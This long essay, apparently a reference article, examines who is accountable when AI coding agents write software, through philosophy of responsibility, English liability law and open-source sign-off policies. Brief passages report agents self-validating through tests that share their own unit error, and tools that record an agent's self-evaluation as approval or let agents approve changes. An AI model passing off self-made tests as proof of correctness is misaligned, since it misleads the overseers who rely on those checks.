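# Who answers for AI-written code: developers, control and legal liability

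## What it means to answer for code that an AI wrote

Responsibility for AI-written code is an ethical and legal question about who has to explain what happened, repair the damage and pay for it when the code causes harm. The question has become practical because many developers now deliver software they have not fully read. A developer is the person or firm that hands software over to a client, an employer, a shared project or the public, so that others come to rely on it. The tool maker is the company that supplies the AI. Lawyers often call the tool maker a developer too, which can cause confusion when a programmer uses one company's AI to build another company's app.

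Answering for code can mean being accountable, morally responsible or liable for it. Accountability means having to explain an outcome, put it right and bear its consequences. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for the outcome. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or exposure to a legal penalty. These do not always go together. A firm may owe compensation for an accident that nobody would blame it for. A programmer may also deserve blame for a loss without any court making them repay it. The difference matters because one familiar argument moves from the moral claim that nobody is responsible for what they cannot control to a conclusion about who should pay.

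### How developers produce code with AI

Dan Shapiro describes six levels of AI involvement in programming, numbered zero to five, modelled on the levels of driving automation and summarised by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). At level zero, a tool proposes the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects them, or else copies snippets from a chatbot. At level one, the model writes unimportant or routine pieces and a person reviews everything. At level two, it works alongside the programmer, who still reviews every line. By level three, the model writes most of the code and the programmer reviews it full-time. At level four, the person works on specifications and plans, much like an engineering manager, while AI systems do the rest. At level five, which Shapiro calls the "dark factory" after robot factories that run with the lights off, AI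 turns a specification into software and nobody looks at the code.

The upper levels depend on coding agents. A coding agent is an AI system that combines a large language model with the ability to operate other software, so that it can plan a task, write code, run it and change it over many steps with little supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical moment when the agent stops midway through a task to request permission to run a command or modify the project's files, and the developer approves or refuses. The developer is therefore judging the agent's actions as well as the text it writes. For instance, a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code. Agents have spread quickly. The paper cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported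 using them, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026, in which 59% did.

A few teams already work at level five. StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, made its methods public in February 2026. The rules of its AI team, set out by McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, forbid humans to write or review code. Instead, the humans design the system that produces the software and look for ways to show that the software is sound. Willison, who saw a demonstration, reported that a huge share of the effort went into testing, tooling and simulations of related systems, and that some of the team had more than twenty years' experience with software that has to be reliable. Code can therefore be checked even if no human reads it. Even so, Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) presents the practice as an inversion of how people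 assign responsibility for software, because such a team treats human review, which others consider a safeguard, as an obstacle.

Most professional work seems to fall somewhere in between. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The respondents were paid volunteers recruited through social media and an online recruitment platform, so the results don't represent developers in general. Of these users, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for that profession. In that survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% said they understand the intent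 of such code and not every detail. The sponsor sells AI code review, so it benefits from the message that human reviewers are struggling. The two sets of answers are roughly consistent if "review" covers everything from close reading to a quick look.

### The people in the chain, and an example

Several parties stand between an AI model and the person it ends up harming. The first is the tool maker, which may be two companies, one that trained the model and another that built a coding tool around it. An individual programmer sets the task, approves or refuses the agent's actions and decides when the work is finished. That programmer usually has an employer, which signs the contract and takes the fee. The client uses the software, and there may also be a third party who has dealt only with the client. One person can fill more than one of these roles. About a third of Wu and colleagues' respondents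 were freelance or independent developers, who are both programmer and firm.

People in the software industry disagree about who is accountable for AI-written code. LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another agent reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

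In an invented case, a small software firm supplies an app that controls the heaters in a client's holiday flats. An employee has a coding agent write the app's 6,000 lines of code, runs the agent's own tests, and delivers the code without reading any of it. At one point the code mistakenly treats a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. Seventy degrees is a comfortable room temperature in Fahrenheit but hot enough to injure in Celsius. A guest suffers burns, at a cost of 200,000 euros. Separately, a faulty update to the app deletes the client's bookings, which costs the client 30,000 euros.

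Such an error can survive testing if the same agent wrote both the program and the tests. A software test runs part of a program and compares the result with the one the test's writer expected. If the agent makes the same mistake about units in both places, the program's wrong result matches the wrong expected result, and the test passes. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst whom Kerner interviewed, would let AI help with review but would not rely on the agent that generated the code as its final validator. The setting is also realistic. Of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 32% worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm.

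Courts treat the two losses differently. The guest has a bodily injury and no contract with the software firm, while the client has lost data and money and does have a contract.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose someone asks the employee who is responsible for the burns, and the employee truthfully replies that the AI wrote the code. Whether that answers the question depends on what "responsible" means. The standard guide is a classification that the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published in 1967 and reprinted a year later in *Punishment and Responsibility*. According to Gardner's *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), Hart and the American philosopher Joel Feinberg independently showed that writers on the subject had been switching between senses of the word without noticing, and that some implausible claims had been accepted as a result.

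Hart gives the example of a sea captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses the ship and everyone else aboard. Karin Boxer discusses the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain has role responsibility for the safety of the passengers and crew, meaning that their safety is part of the job. Hart also counts as a role a task that someone has simply agreed to take on, such as looking after the food or the maps when two friends go mountaineering. In the heater case, the employee has this kind of role because they took on the job of producing the app, even if they typed none of the code.

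The captain always maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss, meaning only that they caused it. As Boxer points out, anything can be responsible in this causal sense, including animals, objects, weather and a person's failure to act. The doctors, who rejected a rumour that the captain was insane, were judging his capacity responsibility, which is roughly the ability to appreciate reasons and act on them. An ordinary adult programmer has that ability.

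The remaining kind is liability responsibility, which Hart divided into legal and moral responsibility. A criminal court found the captain guilty of negligent conduct, and a civil court held the captain liable for the loss of life and property. Hart added that the captain is morally responsible for the deaths. Boxer notes that we say a living person *was* responsible for a loss when we mean that they caused it, and *is* responsible when we mean that they must still answer for it.

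Like the captain's remark about the storms, "the AI wrote it" names a cause without settling whose job the app was, whether that person was capable of doing the job properly, or who is now to blame or has to pay. Nor is it the only cause, since the guest would also have escaped injury if the employee had found the error before delivery. Causes can still affect liability. If the storms had been so violent that a sober captain would have lost the ship as well, then the drinking did not sink it, and that would matter a great deal to the captain's defence. But it would be only one step in the argument about whether he is liable.

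Gardner thinks that Hart's scheme gives too much weight to blame and punishment. He holds that the most basic kind of responsibility is the ability to give an account of oneself, by offering a justification or an excuse, and that people often want that account for its own sake. This is close to what accountability means at work. The employee in the heater case may have no idea why the program mixes up its units, but can still explain, well or badly, why they delivered 6,000 lines without reading them.

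### The legal routes

Someone who wants compensation needs a legal basis for holding another person liable. *FutureProof* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve, starts from two sources of liability: responsibilities that people take on voluntarily, and those that the law imposes whether or not they agreed.

Parties take on contractual liability voluntarily, by making a binding promise. A party that breaks the promise must compensate the other party. The promise may be to take reasonable care or to achieve a particular result, and someone who promised a result and failed to achieve it has broken the contract however careful they were.

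A person is liable in negligence, even without an agreement, for foreseeable harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care where they owed it. Strict liability does not require fault, so the injured person need not show that anyone was careless. The best-known example is the law on defective products. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another committed, typically an employer for an employee's wrong, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A related idea is the non-delegable duty, whose holder stays liable even after giving the task to someone else.

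In criminal cases, by contrast, the state prosecutes in order to punish. Hart observed in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* that advanced legal systems make punishment for serious crimes depend on certain mental conditions, so a person who was unconscious, or mistaken about the physical consequences of their movements, is not liable to be punished. Civil claims for compensation depend much less on the defendant's state of mind.

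Several of these routes can apply to a single accident, against different people. If none applies, the victim bears the loss.

### The UK Taskforce's Legal Statement

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, in which it tries to set out how these routes apply under English law when AI causes the harm. The Taskforce aims to promote the use of English law for new technology and to clarify how that law applies. It is an initiative of the LawtechUK programme with support from the Ministry of Justice, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce legal statement on AI harms* (2026), a notice from the chambers of one of the drafters. Six lawyers wrote the text with advice from a wider expert group, and a public consultation on a draft ran until February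 2026.

The Statement is neither legislation nor a judgment, so it does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will consider it and find it persuasive. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker sat on the expert group, so his praise for the Statement deserves slightly less weight. The larger reason for caution is that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so the Statement is a forecast by well-placed lawyers of what judges will do.

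The Taskforce dealt only with unintended harm, and only under the private law of England and Wales. Whittaker lists data protection, intellectual property and the use of AI by public authorities among the topics it left out. The Taskforce borrowed its list of participants from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute: data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. "Developer" in that list means a company that builds AI, so the firm in the heater case, which uses an AI system to write an ordinary program, counts as a user.

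An AI system has no legal personality in English law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's conclusion that the system therefore cannot owe duties or incur liability. In Hart's terms, "the AI was responsible" can be true in an English court only in the causal sense, and any liability has to fall on a person or a company.

The Taskforce defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the draft treats something as autonomous if it can generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. The draft associates autonomy with an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning connecting the two, and limited user control over the output. The drafters defined AI by its autonomy rather than by a technique such as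 machine learning because they thought autonomy was the source of the legal uncertainty. Their definition therefore already includes much of what a developer might want to plead, that the user of an AI system cannot fully control its output. But it doesn't cover the decisions whether to read that output, test it or deliver it to a client, all of which the employee made in the heater case.

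## The view that whoever delivers the code answers for it

Many programmers think those decisions are enough to make whoever delivers the code answerable for it, whichever tool wrote it. Some who argue this most firmly use coding agents all the time.

### Willison's rule

In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) recounts a story he kept hearing, in which a junior engineer has an AI tool write a huge change to a program and submits it untested as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a shared project. Colleagues or volunteers then have to find out whether it works. Willison calls this "a dereliction of duty as a software developer" because the engineer has left the real work to the reviewers. Almost anyone can now get a model to produce a thousand lines of code, so he thinks the valuable contribution is code that comes with evidence that it works.

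Willison wants two kinds of evidence that a change works. First the developer runs the program by hand, checks that the change does what it should, and tries unusual cases to see what breaks. Then they add an automated test that passes with the change in place and fails without it. Coding agents can do much of this, and Willison wants developers to make them do it. But he warns against letting the automated test replace the manual one, and admits that he has quickly regretted doing so almost every time he tried.

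The heater case from the previous section suggests that he is right about this. The agent's test expects the wrong temperature, so it passes with the agent's code and fails without it, as Willison asks. A manual test might have caught the mistake, because an employee who set a room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit and then checked the heater would have noticed it. But if the app uses Fahrenheit only on phones with American settings, an employee who tried it on a European phone would have seen nothing wrong.

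Willison ends with a premise that programmers like to quote, that "a computer can never be held accountable". The line comes from a page of IBM training material, reportedly from 1979, but its origin is poorly documented. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image of the page to a tweet from February 2017. The person who posted it lost the original in a flood in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched for the presentation several times without finding it. This evidence is too weak to cite the line as IBM policy, but the premise doesn't depend on IBM's authority. An AI system can't be fired for a buggy pull request, as the web developer Judis remarked when endorsing Willison's post, and it has no money to pay compensation with.

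IBM's trainer and Willison drew different conclusions from the same premise. The trainer concluded that a computer must never make a management decision, which limits what people may delegate to it. Willison lets the agent do most of the work and has a person answer for the result. A firm that followed the trainer's 1979 rule might have to stop agents from merging code without a person's approval, however good their tests were.

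### From the computer to the developer

The premise also doesn't single out the developer. If the computer cannot answer for the code, the employer, the tool maker or nobody at all might be the one who does. To reach the developer, the argument needs further steps, which go roughly like this:

1. The developer chose to use the AI tool for the job.
2. The developer chose to deliver what it produced.
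3. By delivering it, the developer vouched for it to people who had no part in making it.
4. The developer was the last person who could have stopped it from reaching them.
5. So the developer answers for the harm it does.

The choice of tool is the weakest reason to hold the programmer responsible, because the employer may have picked the tool and set the deadline.

The decision to deliver is much harder to excuse. Perhaps nobody could be sure of finding every fault in 6,000 lines of code, but the employee in the heater case could have held the code back or told the client that nobody had read it. A defender of the view can therefore accept that coding agents are unpredictable and still point to a choice the developer controlled. The guest had no such choice, since people who use software can rarely inspect it and so rely on what the supplier tells them.

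If this reasoning required faultless code, though, it would forbid all software, since large programs written by hand also contain undiscovered faults. Willison asks for "proven" code, but he describes evidence, which can be stronger or weaker. The sensible version of his rule is that developers should deliver only code they have checked well enough. Under that rule, a developer who checked well and was unlucky differs from one who never checked. It is fair to ask both to explain the failure and fix it, but it is hard to see why the first deserves the same blame.

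The claim about the last person able to stop the code has a similar problem, because having the power to refuse a delivery doesn't make someone able to tell a good one from a bad one.

Some of the most experienced users of coding agents have dealt with this by keeping a good deal of control. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analyses what four early adopters wrote about their work in 2025. They were Willison, Peter Steinberger, Armin Ronacher, who used agents on production infrastructure, and Mitchell Hashimoto, who documented session by session how he built and shipped a single feature. All four handed over a substantial part of the programming, but they settled the purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating anything, and they kept decisions about the architecture and the choice of technologies. Agents could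 draft specifications or suggest alternatives but had no authority to decide.

The researchers say that accountability in these cases rests firmly with humans. Their 2026 survey of practitioners found that this was still fundamentally true, although agents had become much more involved. They chose the four for their established reputations and the quality of what they had built, so the cases show how skilled people work when they are careful. Such a developer can accept accountability and keep enough control to make it fair, whereas the employee who delivers 6,000 unread lines has accepted accountability without keeping that control.

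### What a sign-off certifies

Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and change, have had to turn this view into rules, because they accept work from strangers. Many of them rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin, or DCO. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* describes it as a short certification that each individual developer makes when contributing code. The contributor typically makes it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to the contribution. It has four clauses, the first three of which are alternatives. In the copy that the email program OfflineIMAP's developers use, OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, the contributor certifies one of the following:

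- (a) They created the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.
- (b) The contribution builds on earlier work which, to the best of their knowledge, has an appropriate open-source licence, and that licence gives them the right to submit the work with modifications.
- (c) Someone else who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to them directly, and they have not changed it.

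Under clause (d), the contributor also accepts that the contribution and the sign-off are public and that the project may keep the record indefinitely.

Code from an AI model does not fit these clauses well. Clause (c) does not cover code that comes straight from an agent, because it requires another person to have already certified the work. Clause (b) depends on the licence of earlier work, and a programmer usually cannot tell which earlier work, if any, a model has drawn on. That leaves clause (a), which depends on what counts as creating something "in part" and on whether the contributor has the right to submit the rest.

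The clauses all concern the right to submit the code. None covers whether the code works, whether it is safe or whether the contributor has read it, so a contributor could truthfully sign off a change that causes crashes.

### The Linux kernel's policy

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, created the DCO and have since added the missing duties for AI-assisted work. In late 2025, Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy at a meeting of the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers insisted on human accountability and did not want purely machine-generated submissions. Levin promised to write this down but made no promise to enforce it, and the policy came out with Linux 7.0.

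The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* currently forbids AI agents to add a sign-off, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human who submits the code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An AI assistant may find a bug and write the fix, but it must never send anything itself. Under the companion *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors may submit only what they understand and can defend. If a contributor ignores this rule, maintainers may reject the work without reviewing it in detail.

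That is accountability among colleagues. The policy gives a maintainer grounds to turn a contribution away and to expect answers from the person who sent it, but it does not promise compensation to anybody whose computer fails. The kernel's licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License, disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows. (European product law has a separate exemption for non-commercial open-source software.)

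For most of 2026 the kernel's developers also wanted a public record of AI use. An earlier version of the policy asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to each change. In July, Corbet (2026) circulated a proposal on the kernel's mailing list to stop naming the model in the tag, because naming it gave software companies free advertising. He said at least one maintainer was already removing the tags. In a related thread, one participant pointed out that nobody could enforce the rule, since a contributor could deny having used AI and there would be no definite proof. Another participant had suggested recording how far the contributor had relied on the model, up to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner (2026) replied that the kernel should drop the general rule and let the maintainers of each part set their own.

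By October, Levin was proposing to remove the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a forthcoming version carried it, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator and lead developer, argued in the same discussion that contributors should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. He suggested sarcastically that the project might as well ban compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. The current policy no longer mentions the tag, but under the companion guidelines, contributors should still be open about which tools they used and for what.

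Torvalds's comparison is a good argument that developers answer for their code, since nobody excuses a faulty program because a compiler produced the final instructions. It is less useful for deciding how much checking they should do. Programmers trust a compiler without reading its output because it translates precise text according to published rules and many other people have tested it on the same language. A coding agent has to infer what a loosely worded request means, so a developer may need to check its output far more closely than a compiler's.

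LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that without the tag, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. That is a fair complaint about investigation, since a project might want to know whether one model keeps making the same mistake. But it doesn't affect the kernel's accountability rule, under which the person who signed a change answers for it whether or not a model wrote it. The tag was also a poor guide to where faults came from, since it appeared on perhaps a fraction of the AI-assisted changes.

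### Node.js and QEMU

In early 2026, developers of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, argued over whether a contributor could honestly sign for AI-written code. One of them had used Claude Code, a coding agent, over Christmas 2025 to write a virtual file system of almost 19,000 lines across about 80 files, and he disclosed this from the start. In his account, Adventures in Nodeland's *The DCO Debate* (2026), he says he designed the architecture and checked every line, while the agent did the repetitive work.

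Another collaborator objected that the certificate puts the burden of proof on the person who signs it, and that nobody can be confident where code came from if a model trained on material under many different licences produced it. Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. He argued that calling the model a tool doesn't answer this objection, because the command that copies files is also a tool, and using it to copy someone else's code would still break the rules. He started a petition asking the project's technical committee to vote against AI-assisted development in the core of Node.js.

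The contributor had support from lawyers for the OpenJS Foundation, the project's legal home, who saw no conflict with the DCO. Chris Wright and Richard Fontana of the software company Red Hat had argued that nobody read the DCO as requiring every line to be the contributor's own creative expression, because ordinary contributions have always contained routine material. When the contributor published his account in March 2026, a vote on disclosure was still to come. He also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently given him free subscriptions, though he had paid for the one he used on this project.

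He compares himself to his grandmother, whose pasta was hers even though she made it with a machine, and writes, "If there's a bug, it's my responsibility." That promise is admirable, but it goes beyond what the DCO required him to certify. The dispute was about licensing, and both sides could have agreed that he must fix the bugs.

The developers of QEMU, an open-source program that imitates one kind of computer on another, read the same certificate and reached the opposite conclusion. In 2025 they adopted a policy of declining any contribution they believed contained AI-generated content. They reasoned that the copyright and licence status of such content was legally unsettled, so it was unclear how a contributor could comply with clauses (b) or (c), and they were unwilling to take the legal risk. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*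 that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions over copyright, licensing and poor quality, but she gives no count.

A ban of this kind is consistent with the view that the signer answers for everything, but adds the principle that nobody should sign for something they have no way of knowing. QEMU's developers applied that principle to the origin of the code, but it is just as reasonable for faults.

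### Authorship and responsibility

The grandmother's pasta example suggests that a developer answers for the code because it is, in some sense, theirs. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, a September research note, shows that the view doesn't depend on the code being the developer's. He imagines a model that adds a division by zero to a university's enrolment program. The developer glances at the change and approves it, the program fails, and a student cannot enrol. Camargo thinks that the model produced the faulty expression and that approving it did not make the developer its author. There are further questions about who should have caught the fault, who owed the student a working service and who must now restore it, and each may have a different answer.

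Developers seem able to separate feeling that they own code from accepting accountability for it. Camargo cites an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt less ownership of code as the AI contributed more to it, but their willingness to accept accountability for software in live use stayed comparatively stable. A developer can therefore truthfully call the code someone else's, or nobody's, and still have to answer for delivering it.

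But Camargo doesn't place all the responsibility on the person who approved the change. He would hold someone responsible only if they made a relevant contribution, a duty applied to them, and evidence connects the two. He also cites Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If the university gave the developer ten minutes to review a week's worth of changes, an investigation that looked only at the developer would miss the most useful thing to fix, which is the lack of review time.

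### What an approval records

A sign-off identifies who made a contribution and may show that they accepted a duty, but it is much weaker evidence that they carried it out. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) looked for evidence that duties were carried out in the documents that govern agent-written code. They collected 121 items, including the documentation of four coding agents and eighteen policy documents from seven providers, and followed the work through nine events, from assigning the task to deploying the software. At each event they asked who was allowed to act, who acted and under what identity, who had to check, who bore the consequences under the provider's terms, and what record remained.

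Farrag and Saber found that an approval shows that someone with the authority to approve did so, but not what that person understood. The terms of Cursor, one of the four tools, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, yet its documentation describes a product that carries out an evaluation and records the result as an approval. Nothing in the documents they collected would record that the user had done the checking. Farrag and Saber add that, long before agents existed, approvals recorded less than people assumed. They consider it new that, in a design like Cursor's, the judgement behind an approval need not be a person's.

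The last chance to stop a change also differs between tools. One of the four bars the agent from merging its own pull request, and another makes a person retry the action when the agent is in automatic mode. A third lets an agent approve changes below a configured level of risk, and the fourth only offers advice. When an agent approves a low-risk change, the last human decision about it may have been made months earlier, by someone who chose the risk setting and so accepted a general risk without seeing the fault.

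These findings describe what vendors publish, not what programmers do. They are also somewhat unreliable, since other readers checked eight claims that something was missing from the documentation and refuted five. The central point still holds, because an approval is a click that looks the same whether the person read for three hours or not at all.

Projects can learn more by questioning the signer. The Node.js contributor suggests asking whether the signer understands what the code does, can explain the design and respond to criticism without going back to the AI, and could maintain the code a year from now. A maintainer can ask these questions before accepting a change. The client in the heater case could have asked them too, but probably wouldn't have known to. The guest never met the employee, so had no chance to ask.

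The rule is also becoming harder to follow for the people who defend it. Willison used to draw a firm line between responsible work with agents and "vibe coding", in which a person leaves the code and its internal design to the AI. In May, Willison (2026) reported a "disturbing realization" that the two had started to converge in his own work. He has decades of experience and had written the rule down less than six months earlier.

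Suppose the employee had signed for the heater app as kernel contributors do, taking full responsibility. The client would then know whom to call, and the employee could not refer the client to a chatbot. Whether the employee deserves blame for the burns would still depend on whether a reasonable amount of reading or testing would have uncovered the confusion between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

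## The view that nobody is responsible for what they cannot control

The employee might reply that they never controlled what the agent wrote, and that it is unfair to hold people responsible for things they cannot control. Most people accept that principle elsewhere. Nobody blames a bus passenger for the driver's mistake. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. People are responsible only for what they control.
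2. Developers do not control what an AI model writes.
3. So developers are not responsible for what an AI model writes.

Anyone who uses this as a defence also needs a fourth line:

4. So developers are not responsible for the harm that the code does.

The third line follows from the first two if the words keep the same meaning throughout, but the fourth does not follow from the third. Suppose a cook serves wild mushrooms that a stranger picked, without ever checking them, and the guests fall ill. The cook isn't responsible for the picking but is responsible for the poisoning, because they served the meal. The fourth line follows only if we assume that a developer can become responsible for the harm only by writing the code. Defenders of Willison's rule would deny that, since they base responsibility on the decision to deliver the code.

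### The control condition

Philosophers call the first premise the control condition. Rudy Hiller (2016) states it schematically as the claim that an agent is morally responsible for an action only if the action is under that agent's control. The condition explains why coercion, involuntary movement and ignorance work as excuses. In *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel (1979) connects the idea with Kant and finds it hard to give up. He observes that, however bad the outcome, blame stops seeming appropriate once people learn that someone could not control what happened.

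A related principle, usually credited to Kant, is that "ought implies can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. As Nagel reads him, Kant thought that virtue must be possible for everyone because morality demands it of everyone. If no developer can guarantee that 6,000 lines of code are free of faults, no developer has a moral duty to guarantee it. But the principle doesn't excuse anyone from doing what they can, and the employee could have tried out a heater or warned the client.

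The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think that a person can be responsible for something they could not have prevented. Suppose the firm's release system would have sent out the heater app at midnight whatever the employee did. The employee doesn't know this and releases the app at five o'clock without a second thought. They could not have kept the app from the client, but they still seem responsible for the client getting it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the employee lacks regulative control, the power to make things turn out otherwise, but can still have guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way is moderately responsive to reasons. Roughly, this means that someone deciding in that way would regularly recognise good reasons to act differently and would act on at least some of them.

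On this account, an employee has guidance control over delivering the app if they would have held it back after a colleague's warning. But if they never thought about units, they don't have guidance control over the agent's confusion of Fahrenheit with Celsius, because no decision of theirs produced that error.

### Moral luck

The control condition, if applied strictly, excuses far more than most people would accept. Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If that neglect leads to the death of a child who runs into the road, the driver will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has only minor carelessness to regret. He is equally careless in both cases, and the difference in outcome is due to chance. Nagel calls this moral luck, where the blame someone receives depends partly on factors beyond their control. He identifies roughly four kinds: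 luck in what sort of person you are, in the situations you face, in the earlier causes of what you do, and in how your actions turn out.

Luck in outcomes affects software too. Imagine two employees at different firms who deliver the same heater app without reading its code. One client's guests all use phones set to Celsius, so nobody triggers the fault. The other client has an American guest whose phone is set to Fahrenheit, and that guest gets burned. If blame may depend only on what people control, both employees are to blame for delivering unread code and neither is to blame for the burns. So even the strictest version of the control condition removes only the extra blame for the injury.

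Nagel suggests that people judge negligence as if they multiplied the degree of fault by the seriousness of the outcome. A terrible injury would then add little blame for a careful developer who was unlucky, because the fault is close to zero, but much more for one who never checked the code. Nagel doesn't think this practice is easy to justify. He thinks it resembles strict liability, which may be useful in law but makes little sense to him as a way of judging people.

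He also does not think that the trouble refutes the control condition. He considers the paradox real, because character and circumstances are also largely beyond a person's control, and taking them all into account leaves almost nothing to blame anyone for. Rudy Hiller thinks the paradox goes away if responsibility requires only that a person is capable of doing the right thing for the right reasons. Either way, the strict condition would excuse the user of a coding agent, but also the programmer who types every line by hand, the tool maker and the manager. A developer who wants to be excused while those people stay responsible has to point to something special about AI.

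### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known attempt to do so is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary machines, which come with a manufacturer's manual setting out what they will do. The manual transfers control to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. Similarly, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

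Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a machine that goes on learning to be responsible for what it does. He calls this a responsibility gap. In his example, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias doesn't believe that society can avoid this gap by giving up learning machines, since simpler ones cannot do the same work.

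He also describes how programmers lost control in stages. A traditional programmer writes every statement and can find and fix every error. The designer of a neural network can find out what it has learned only by testing it. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the program, so a layer of machine-generated code comes between the programmer and the product, much as seems to happen with a coding agent.

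But unlike the lift, the heater app is an ordinary program that stays the same until someone changes it, however unpredictable the agent that wrote it. A competent programmer can read, run and correct it before any guest comes near a heater. Matthias's later paper, *From coder to creator*, again concerns machines that learn while they operate and that people cannot supervise in real time. His argument applies much better to the commands an agent runs while it works than to code waiting for review, because a command may delete a database before anyone can react.

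Matthias allows that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons as well as in principle, and cost is a large part of why firms don't read AI-written code. For a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, he considers having a human expert check the machine, but rejects this because the system is meant for places that have no such expert. A software firm, by contrast, usually employs someone who could check the code, but has decided that checking would cost too much. The firm controls that decision, even though it may be the right one.

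*The Start Button Problem* (2025) concludes that no proposal for closing the moral gap has enough support to count as settled. Part of the difficulty is that there may be several gaps. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists. In a culpability gap, nobody can legitimately take the blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain why a decision came about, and in a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from public bodies. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

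The last of these describes the heater firm fairly well, since nobody there knew enough about the code to prevent the burns. But they didn't know because they hadn't looked, and they could have learned enough in an afternoon. Their ignorance is therefore a weak basis for claiming that nobody is to blame.

### Code that nobody understands

In *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Oxford Political Review, March 2026), Xiaolong (James) Wang, a graduate student in foreign service, applied this worry to AI-written software. He imagines an autonomous car hitting a pedestrian because of a fault in its braking software. The engineers had an AI write the software and never read it, the AI company says it only supplied a tool, and the manufacturer cannot explain the system it sold. When a court asks who is responsible, nobody answers. Wang argues that the law has always assumed that some human understands the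 code, and that this assumption fails with vibe coding.

The example treats code that nobody has understood as if it were code that nobody could understand. The engineers could have read the braking software, and it would have been sensible to do so before putting it in a car. They could also have tested it thoroughly without reading it, much as StrongDM's team does. Wang rejects a requirement that developers validate AI output, calling it "legally coherent but technically incoherent", because having to read the code would defeat the purpose of vibe coding. But a rule can defeat the purpose of a risky practice without being incoherent, as speed limits do with street racing.

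There is also no legal vacuum. Wang himself discusses European rules that make firms liable for flaws they never knew about. He concludes that a developer can be liable for a hidden flaw under the law, but not if liability depends on the developer's capacity. This is a serious objection to the law's fairness, but Wang still accepts that the law has someone to hold liable.

Programmers share some of his concern. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the programmer pragdave compares developers who don't understand what they asked for, or what they got, to passengers. He recommends never having an AI write code that you could not have written yourself. Developers who follow this rule can check the code but may still neglect to. The employee in the heater case, for instance, may have been capable of writing the app.

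### The nearest human takes the blame

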